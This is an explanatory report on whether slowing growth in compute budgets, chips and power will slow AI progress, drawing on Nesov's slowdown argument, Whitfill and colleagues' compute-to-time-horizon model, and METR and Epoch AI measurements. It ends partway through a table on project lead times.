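# Whether the forces behind past technology surges can sustain the pace of AI progress

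## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Most of today's leading systems are large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and then improve by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. Their abilities have grown quickly since the late 2010s, as have company spending on them, the supply of the specialised chips that run them, and competition among companies and states to lead the field.

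Some researchers and forecasters expect AI progress to slow because they think spending cannot keep multiplying. Another argument is that the wars and Cold War contests behind earlier bursts of technical progress either have no counterpart in AI or do not last. Each of these claims could be right while another is wrong.

### What goes into a better model

A developer can improve a model by doing more calculation or by getting more out of each calculation. Engineers call the amount of calculation compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the amount used to train one model. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 in 2022. His post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) is among the fullest statements of the slowdown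 argument. The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field.

Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, rather than for final training runs or serving users. It contributes to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. Gains from algorithmic progress multiply gains from additional training compute. If a developer uses four times as much training compute as last year and each unit goes 3.5 times as far, the new model has fourteen times last year's "effective" compute.

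How much compute a budget buys depends on price-performance, the amount of compute per inflation-adjusted dollar. Nesov uses an Epoch AI estimate that price-performance improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Much of the spending on compute is capital expenditure, or capex, which goes to long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Capex on a cluster of chips is larger than the cost of any one model, because the cluster serves many training runs and many users over its life. Epoch AI therefore projects hundreds of billions of dollars for the hardware behind a leading model of 2030 but only billions for that model's own share of the cost.

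### Two measures of progress

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks developers use to compare AI models, tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers have two main ways around this.

The time horizon is a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, give AI agents the same tasks, and find the task length, in human working time, at which the agents succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months, or grew roughly 3.3-fold a year. An agent's time horizon is shorter at higher success rates, so one that completes two-hour tasks half the time can complete only shorter tasks 80% of the time.

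The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. Its statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The standard model there ties a student's expected score to the gap between the student's ability and the exam's difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the technical paper behind the index, explains that when two AI models have taken the same benchmark, the overlap gives information about both, and that enough overlaps put every model and benchmark on one scale. Epoch AI set the scale's arbitrary units by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150, as a staff member explained in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

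In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. One of them, o1-mini, scored about 137. Since then the top score has risen 14 points a year, against 6 for models without such reasoning. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a few days later. Growth of 14 points a year from o1-mini's score would have reached only about 167 by then, so on this measure, at least, no slowdown has begun. Small differences deserve little weight, though. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra 166, while the November newsletter gave it 169. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, which may account for the gap.

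Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration of the index to April 2024 and a 40 per cent acceleration of time horizons to October 2024, and loosely links both to reasoning models. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both favour tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers can train reasoning models most easily on such tasks, so both measures could overstate progress in the same way.

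A constant pace also means something different on each measure. The index rises by the same number of points each year, while time horizons double at regular intervals. In a slowdown, the index would gain fewer points a year or time horizons would take longer to double.

### Level and growth

The argument concerns how fast the inputs grow, not how large they are. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on training compute in its first year and multiplies its budget by 2.5 each year, while price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 each year. After the third year, the budget stays flat.

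| Year | Budget | Compute per dollar (year 1 = 1) | Compute bought (year 1 = 1) | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 | |
| 2 | $25 billion | 1.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 times |
| 3 | $62.5 billion | 2.0 | 12.3 | 3.5 times |
| 4 | $62.5 billion | 2.7 | 17.2 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | $62.5 billion | 3.8 | 24.0 | 1.4 times |

In year 5 the lab is spending as much as it ever has and training with more compute than ever before, and its models are still improving. But a tenfold increase in compute, which took less than two years while the budget was rising, takes nearly seven on the flat budget. This matters because each doubling of compute seems to have produced roughly the same improvement in ability, so a lab that takes longer to double its compute also takes longer to make each improvement. In a model by Whitfill and colleagues, growth in time horizons slows in exact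 proportion to growth in compute.

Applying the same reasoning to real AI systems, Nesov estimated that the compute of a leading training system was growing by a factor of about 3.55 a year between 2022 and 2026. Better price-performance accounted for a factor of 1.4, and fast-rising budgets accounted for the rest. If budgets stopped rising around 2028, compute would then grow by a factor of only 1.4 a year. It would have grown about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

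A one-off source of growth is a driver that adds to growth only until it reaches a ceiling. Rising budgets are one example, and a rising share of the world's chips is another. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of installed AI chips grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, while the computing power used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to five. The runs can grow faster than the stock of chips because each uses only about 2.5 per cent of it. At those rates, a single run would need every leading AI chip in the world in roughly five to seven years. In practice, growth in the runs would have to slow sooner, because developers also need chips for experiments and for their customers.

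Readers of Nesov's post disputed how far growth would drop. One split growth into better chips, more chips and a larger share of chips for each run, and expected compute to keep growing about 1.56 times a year because factories would still expand. Nesov replied that the largest AI companies of 2050 might each spend about three times as much a year as the largest projects of 2027–2029 cost, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward from 2050 to perhaps 2045. The first reader pointed out that this is equivalent to budgets rising 10% a year, which gives nearly the same 1.56. Nesov agreed with the average but expected a painful slump in the early 2030s, then faster growth in investment from a lower base. Another reader pointed out that chip makers pay for research out of sales, so if spending on AI chips levelled off, price-performance might also stop improving at its old rate.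 Nesov granted that this would deepen the slowdown but doubted that the link between sales and chip progress had been strong so far. Even with the revised figures, compute would grow at around a third of its recent rate.

### Three kinds of technology surge

A technology surge is a period of years in which a technology improves much faster than before or after. Surges differ in who funds them and why, and the funder's motive strongly affects how they end.

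Crisis funding is money a government spends on research in an emergency, when it puts speed above cost. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The budget depends on the emergency, so the government no longer has a reason to pay almost any price once the emergency is over.

Rivalry funding comes from a state that fears a competitor will get ahead. The United States funded the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon in 1969, to compete with the Soviet Union. A rivalry can last much longer than a war, but once a government reaches the goal it was racing towards, it may find the next one hard to justify.

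The third source is private investment in expectation of profit. Investors paid for Britain's railway boom in the 1840s and the telecommunications boom around 2000, and they stopped when the returns disappointed them. Nesov estimates that the largest projects of the telecommunications boom cost $19–26 billion each in 2025 dollars. He uses them to show how a bust can reset the baseline, because companies that spend heavily just before a crash are often not the ones that grow afterwards.

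These labels describe kinds of funding, and one technology can draw on all three. American military and space programmes were the main early buyers of integrated circuits, and commercial demand then sustained the technology for decades. AI today is mostly privately funded, with governments increasingly involved as customers, regulators and rivals. The historical part of the slowdown argument depends on whether that mixture proves more like Apollo's or more like that of integrated circuits.

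### The premises

The argument has four premises, and different evidence would refute each one.

1. The recent pace depends on fast-growing inputs. If AI kept improving at its old rate through several years of slower compute growth, this would be false. It would also be in trouble if algorithmic progress held up in labs whose experimental compute had stopped growing. The test needs patience, because developers take time to learn to use the compute they already have. One reader of Nesov's post expected a slowdown in compute by 2029 to show clearly in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

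2. Much of that growth comes from one-off sources. This fails if the sources renew themselves. AI revenue that rose as fast as the cost of each new generation of models, together with chip factories and power supplies that expanded to match, would let budgets go on multiplying well past the point where Nesov expects them to stop.

3. The forces that powered past surges are absent from AI, or end once a goal is met or money runs short. A government that paid for AI on a wartime scale and kept paying for decades would be a counterexample. Profits large enough to fund each new round of investment would be another, and so would a historical surge that long outlived the goal which started it.

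4. Nothing else makes up the loss. The obvious candidate is AI itself. If AI systems could improve algorithms fast enough without matching growth in compute, a possibility known as software-only acceleration, progress could hold its pace or quicken while budgets stood still.

If all four premises hold, the pace of AI progress will fall. The first two imply that growth in the inputs will slow unless something renews it. The third rules out the most familiar sources of new money, and the fourth rules out a substitute. Each premise can be partly true. If only half of recent progress depended on growing inputs, for example, the fall would be milder. The premises don't determine when the slowdown would begin. Epoch AI sees no single compelling obstacle to current trends before 2030, but counts investor sentiment, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research among the most likely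 causes of a break in them. That forecast is compatible with a slowdown in the 2030s.

People who accept the conclusion need not think that AI progress will stop. Compute that grows by a factor of 1.4 a year still doubles about every two years. Existing abilities would also keep getting cheaper, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is now falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. People who accept the conclusion also need not think that present systems are weak. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. This finding concerns the models' ability in late 2026 and is compatible with any future rate of growth.

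### Earlier versions of the argument

An early version of the argument appears in *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning*, a three-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum. The series challenges what its author saw as Silicon Valley's assumption of indefinite growth, and argues from past data and the methods behind the gains that innovation in machine learning will slow.

Nesov shifted the argument's emphasis from technique to money. He argued that progress would slow if AI had not produced a transformative commercial success by about 2029. He added that natural text for training would run short at about the same time, and that reasoning training might only draw out abilities a model already had. Reasoning models have since climbed the index much faster than other models, which is evidence against that last worry. Nesov did not particularly expect the whole scenario to come true, but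 he thought it too plausible to rule out.

Whitfill and colleagues use equations to link compute to ability. They set premise 4 aside by assuming that a shortage of compute, not of researchers, limits new ideas. Other forecasters say that either AI will become good enough by about 2030 to speed up its own development, or the pace of progress will drop.

Nesov asks what happens if investors stop raising their budgets, but he leaves open whether anyone else would increase funding instead. The history of earlier technology surges, during wars and the Cold War, helps answer that question.

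## How far AI progress depends on growing compute

How much a shortage of new money would slow AI progress depends on how much that progress needs the compute the money buys. If better methods could keep AI improving at its old pace on a fixed stock of chips, flat budgets would do little harm. Whitfill and colleagues make the most explicit case that they could not. They use two equations to argue that when compute growth slows, progress slows in proportion.

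### From compute to time horizons

One equation links compute to ability:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, in minutes. C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for how much more each unit of compute achieves with better methods, so A × C is effective compute. F is the function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. At this stage, Whitfill and colleagues assume only that F has no sudden jumps or corners.

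The other equation, which they take from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of growth through research, describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, E is experimental compute, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra experimental compute speeds up research. At λ = 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed of improvement, and at lower values the gain is smaller. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the proportional growth of A depends on E^λ divided by A^β. As methods get better, a lab therefore needs more experimental compute for the next 1% improvement.

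Suppose experimental compute grows steadily. If methods improve faster than that growth can support, A^β outruns E^λ and improvement slows down. If they improve more slowly than that, improvement speeds up. The process settles where A^β and E^λ grow equally fast, a balance that economists call a steady state:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues use a λ/β of about 0.95 for OpenAI. This means that if the lab's experimental compute doubled twice a year, its methods would improve by 1.9 doublings a year. If experimental compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would fade towards zero, even if the lab kept running as many experiments as before.

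Whitfill and colleagues then assume that a lab splits its research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so that both grow as fast as the total. Putting the equations together gives their main result:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect through better methods. Time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so the terms connecting them must have stayed constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor.

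A time horizon that doubles every seven months goes through 1.7 doublings a year, a 3.3-fold rise. Halving the growth rate of compute means halving its doublings per year, so compute that grew fourfold a year would grow twofold. The time horizon would then go through 0.86 doublings a year, a 1.8-fold rise, and each doubling would take fourteen months. Nesov's flat budgets would slow progress more. Compute growth would drop from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold, and the seven-month doubling time would stretch to about 26 months.

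### The test on two model families

The result will hold in future only if ε stays constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each comes in several sizes, which its developer trained with different amounts of compute but much the same methods. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores.

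This gave them 30 data points. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law appears as a straight line with slope ε. Whitfill and colleagues fitted one line for each pairing of a family with a benchmark, letting the heights differ but keeping the slope the same. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for the different heights (an R-squared of 0.906).

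The points level off somewhat for the largest models. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but no more text. Leading labs have probably increased parameters and text together. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smaller amount that would have given the same training error under an ideal balance of parameters and text, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

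The estimated slope is about 0.45. With methods held fixed, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer, and doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. As a rough check, multiplying 0.454 by 1.95 (which is 1 + λ/β) gives 0.89, so time horizons should grow almost as fast as research compute. At OpenAI, time horizons and research compute did grow at almost the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

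The test shows that returns to compute were close to steady over a roughly 10,000-fold range, and that they were similar for two developers with different methods. But it covers only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues do not call the evidence decisive, and they note that any other theory with a constant ε would predict the same lines. The test also does not check the equation for algorithmic progress, since every model within a family used the same methods. Both families date from before reasoning training became common, and compute used for practising problems may bring different returns from compute used for reading more text.

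A curve, with an R-squared of 0.972, fits the data slightly better than a straight line. If the curve is right, each doubling of compute adds a little less than the one before.

### Forecasts under OpenAI's spending plans

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, excluding compute used to serve users. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, which *The Information* published in September 2025. They assumed that growth would continue at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030 and that price-performance would improve as it had since 2018. On this path, compute growth stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

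AI then reaches 50% reliability in 2033 on tasks that take a skilled person a month, instead of in 2029 under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more doublings remain when it starts, and each takes longer. Suppose time horizons double every seven months before the slowdown and every 21 months after it. Each remaining doubling then adds 14 months of delay, so a milestone six doublings away arrives seven years late. Requiring higher reliability also adds doublings. If a model's 80% time horizon is a quarter as long as its 50% one, reaching the same task length at 80% reliability takes two more doublings, which adds another 28 months of delay.

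With the curved line, in which returns to compute diminish, the forecast delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven. Each milestone takes more doublings of compute, and the extra doublings have to happen in the years when compute is growing slowly. If returns diminish at all, the straight-line forecast is a lower bound on the delay.

### Time horizons measured in 2026

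The projected slowdown in research compute had not begun by late 2026, so that year's measurements cannot test the predicted delays. However, they show that models have progressed well ahead of the forecast's starting trend.

In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The curved version of the model had delayed the one-week milestone by seven years. A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week, so models would reach it around the middle of 2027 at the 3.6-month pace, or early in 2028 at the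 old seven-month pace. Even the later date is about a year before the forecast with no slowdown.

These long horizons are much less certain than the short ones before them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on its older set of tasks are unreliable. When METR (2026) revised that set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

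METR's tasks also come with full instructions, unlike much ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from benchmarks, with data on how AI performs inside two companies. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure (about five doublings) and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, month-long tasks in real research are five doublings further off than METR's measurements suggest, and a compute slowdown would delay them much more.

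Even so, growth in the time horizon on METR's kind of task clearly sped up, which is a problem for the model because its derivation requires time horizons and compute both to have grown at constant rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original 2025 paper, already included an exploratory estimate that growth was about 20% faster in 2023–2025 than in 2019–2025. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. For the proportional rule to hold with its old constants, research compute would also have to be growing about tenfold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models is growing four- to fivefold.

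Reasoning training may explain the gap. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning models, takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. Developers began with very little compute in this kind of training, so they could multiply it much faster than their total budgets. If so, the recent speed-up comes from another one-off source of growth, and the old relation between compute and time horizons might return when that source runs out. Growth had not fallen back by November 2026.

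*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different doubt about extrapolating the relation beyond the data. Fithian refitted the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human working time. He found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take people rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the steady growth up to 2025 took place in that easy range, so its steadiness is partly a result of the scale. Growth should have slowed once models passed half an hour, but it sped up, which suggests that the underlying improvement was even faster than the time horizons show.

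### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress by taking the growth in effective compute that would explain the rise in time horizons and removing the part that came from training compute. They get 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, reports that published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

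The range is wide because labs adopt better methods at the same time as they buy more chips, so a new model usually has both. To separate the two effects, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models of different sizes and dates on one scale of ability. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. If training compute stayed fixed, better methods would add about 0.3 units a year on the paper's scale, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5.

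Each doubling of training compute adds about 0.12 units on the same scale. Epoch AI reports that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, which adds roughly 0.25 units annually. On the central estimate for algorithms, compute accounts for a little under half of progress. Across the range for algorithms, its share runs from a third to about 70%.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute a far larger share of progress to compute in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* For 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold over the period, while the training compute of the top model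 rose about 5,000-fold. They warn that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute growth slows.

The 5,000-fold figure probably exaggerates the growth of compute at the true frontier. The series starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was well behind GPT-4 on its release in 2023. Nesov estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that GPT-4.5, the last top model in the series, took perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 15 times as much as GPT-4. A 7.5-fold improvement in methods is no longer small next to 15-fold growth in compute, and compute would account for a little under 60% of the combined gain, measured in doublings. The training-compute formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, because it counts only parameters and training text.

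Mertens and colleagues found that methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score on the test fell 50-fold over the period. Improving the best model is harder, and their evidence suggests that it has mostly taken more compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) questions whether the two causes can be separated this way. Whitfill and colleagues multiply A by C, which assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. The 2026 paper cites evidence that algorithmic progress in training on text has been faster at the largest scale than at small ones. If so, experiments that vary only compute, like the one on Llama and Qwen, measure the return to compute but not to better methods. Better methods would also be worth less to a lab that could no longer enlarge its training runs, so progress would depend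 more on compute than the simple split implies.

### What feeds algorithmic progress

To predict how AI progress would respond to less compute, a forecaster needs to know why algorithms improved, as well as how much they contributed to past gains. If algorithms supplied half the gains, a slowdown in compute would slow that half too if they improved only because labs ran more experiments each year, but not if they improved for some other reason. This is the main point of disagreement over the first premise. Whitfill and colleagues assume the first case, treating experimental compute as the only input to research.

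They chose the assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. In an appendix, they relax it and let human researchers contribute too. They give labour two-thirds of the weight in research and use an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because compute still contributes directly to training and has always grown much faster than staff.

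The table applies three versions of the assumption to Nesov's flat budgets, with the same values for λ/β and labour's weight.

| What drives algorithmic progress | Share of the old pace that remains | A seven-month doubling time becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 27% | 26 months |
| Compute and human researchers, with staff still growing 1.6-fold a year | 38% | 19 months |
| Something else that keeps growing as before | 62% | 11 months |

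Progress slows in every row because larger training runs are part of the gain in each. The middle row may overestimate progress. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the same investment pays for chips and salaries, so hiring would probably slow along with compute growth, moving the result back towards the first row.

A developer with a flat total of research compute could also make its training runs larger by cutting experiments. In one of their variants, Whitfill and colleagues assume that final training runs use only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, which would let OpenAI make its runs several times larger this way. But the runs would stop growing once training used all the research compute, and by their equation, cutting experiments would slow algorithmic progress in the meantime.

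The third row would describe a world in which AI systems did much of the research and their contribution kept growing. There is some evidence of a move in that direction. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR's researchers thought AI doing research was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3- to 3-fold.

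Outsiders cannot check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. Still, if the researchers are right about the cause, research depends on labour of some kind as well as experimental compute. That would weaken the strict proportional rule, but compute was still growing fast during the study, so the study cannot show how well AI researchers would do with a fixed supply.

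### The lag between compute and progress

In Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, AI progress slows as soon as compute growth does. They acknowledge that some delay is inevitable, if only because labs need time to train a model after they get the chips. The reader of *Slowdown After 2028* who expected a lag of two or three years added that labs also need time to find data for much larger training runs and to carry out those runs without mistakes. In the reader's view, when compute for experiments stops growing, algorithmic progress runs into diminishing returns only gradually, because staff learn to use their existing machines more effectively. The reader guessed, with low confidence, that a complete pause in new compute and hiring would take two or three years to halve the rate of algorithmic progress.

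Suppose experimental compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year and then stopped. Under the second equation, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in about ten months if λ = 1. For the halving to take two or three years, λ would have to be around 0.3 to 0.4, which means that doubling experimental compute speeds up research by only a quarter to a third. Nobody has measured λ well enough to choose between these values. The equation also implies that algorithmic progress adjusts more slowly when compute grows slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assume an instant response, which is reasonable while compute is multiplying every year, so their assumption is weakest in the slowdown they want to forecast.

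With a seven-month doubling time, a two-year lag would allow more than three further doublings, making time horizons about eleven times longer before progress slowed. If compute growth slowed in 2028 and the effect took two years to appear, AI would still reach the one-month milestone at 50% reliability in 2029, as the old trend implied. But milestones for longer tasks and higher reliability would be delayed.

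Progress could stay fast for a while after budgets levelled off, so a better early test of the premise would be how quickly a lab with little new compute improves its methods. Labs keep most of that information to themselves.

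## What chips, data centres and power allow

Labs will have to manage with little new compute only if its supply stops growing quickly. Growth in a lab's training compute can be broken down in two ways. The first is by money: the lab spends more, or each dollar buys more compute. The second is by hardware, where growth comes from faster chips, more chips made for AI, and a larger share of those chips used in each training run. Both breakdowns describe the same growth, so multiplying a factor from one by a factor from the other would count it twice.

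The table uses Nesov's figures from *Slowdown After 2028* for money, and a reader's estimates from the discussion of the post for hardware.

| Account | Source of growth | Recent growth a year | One-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Larger budgets | 2.35 times | Yes, it ends when investors stop raising them |
| Money | Better price-performance | 1.4 times | Mostly not |
| Hardware | Faster chips for the same area of silicon | 1.35 times | Mostly not |
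| Hardware | More chips made for AI | 1.65 times | Partly, because AI can take over existing factory capacity only once |
| Hardware | A larger share of AI chips in each run | 1.5 times | Yes, the share cannot pass 100% |

Either way, the combined growth is about 3.3 times a year, and about three-quarters of the doublings come from sources that are at least partly one-off.

### Nesov's calculation

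Nesov compared the computing power of the systems behind three generations of models. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which together could do about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. By 2024 the leading systems, which trained GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, had about 100,000 newer H100 chips and could do 10²⁰ FLOP a second. For 2026 he used the site under construction for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP a second. That is roughly a 160-fold increase in four years, or about 3.55 times a year.

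His cost figures cover only the last two systems. The 2024 system cost $4–5 billion, including buildings and networking, and he put Abilene at $22–28 billion. Cost therefore rose by a factor of 2.35 a year, while compute per dollar rose by a factor of 1.4. Together these imply that computing power grew about 3.3-fold a year, less than the 3.55-fold rate for 2022 to 2026, because it grew nearly 14-fold from 2022 to 2024 but only about 11-fold from 2024 to 2026. The cost figures leave out the faster first two years, so the split between higher spending and better price-performance is rough.

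At the same pace, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI had become far more capable by then. If budgets stopped growing at $140 billion, further growth would have to come from better price-performance alone, so he estimated that a second 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

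That figure depends heavily on the yearly factor. *AI in 2030* puts the improvement in chips' performance per dollar at 1.3 times a year, and at that rate the second increase would take 29 years. It would take 17 years at the 1.56 times a year that the reader expected.

The reader reached his higher figure by assuming that chip output would still grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and that chips would improve by a factor of 1.2 a year. He suspected that Nesov's method exaggerated the slowdown by holding profit margins fixed, since chip sellers would have to cut prices if investment slowed. Nesov answered that avoidable margins were at most about 60% of a training system's cost, so removing all of them would shorten the 22 years by less than three, and could be done only once. If prices fell before 2029, the gain would come during the fast period and make the later slowdown look sharper.

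Price-performance could also improve more slowly than Nesov assumed. The reader who worried that flat sales would leave too little money for chip research thought efficiency gains could fall to almost nothing, much as Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to fade when experimental compute stops growing. Nesov replied that advances in chip making take many years to reach products, so spending in the 2020s may keep chips improving through the 2030s.

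At least one source of better chips is nearly used up. Developers have learned to train and run models with less precise numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room left. The past decade's speed-up depended on this gain, but Nesov's forecast doesn't, because his figure of 1.4 compares chips at the same precision.

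*AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis in which physical limits leave room for AI hardware to improve at least another 50-fold. At 1.4 times a year, that would take about twelve years. Nesov's scenario needs price-performance to keep improving for 22 years, so either the limit is much higher than 50-fold or a good part of the gain would have to come from cheaper manufacturing.

### The leading labs' share of the world's chips

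The leading labs can get a one-off gain from taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and they still have some way to go before they exhaust it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at about 10–15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably account for less than half. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, image and video generation, and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

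OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more with each watt. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute, and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples, would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

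From then on, the labs could grow only as fast as the whole industry. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or close to 8% of the world's present output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

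The leading AI labs were still increasing their share of the world's compute in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, world compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while spending on compute was rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Growth in spending overstates the labs' gains in compute, however, because the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, worsening price-performance for anyone renting at those prices.

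### Why larger projects take longer

Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that compute growth would slow even if investors remained willing to pay. The returns on AI are uncertain and the sums are enormous, so investors prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns from each step before paying for the next. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

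Each step also takes longer than the last. Lead time, the time from deciding to build something to using it, grows with the size of the project because each new scale requires something that takes longer to build.

| What the lab needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
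| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
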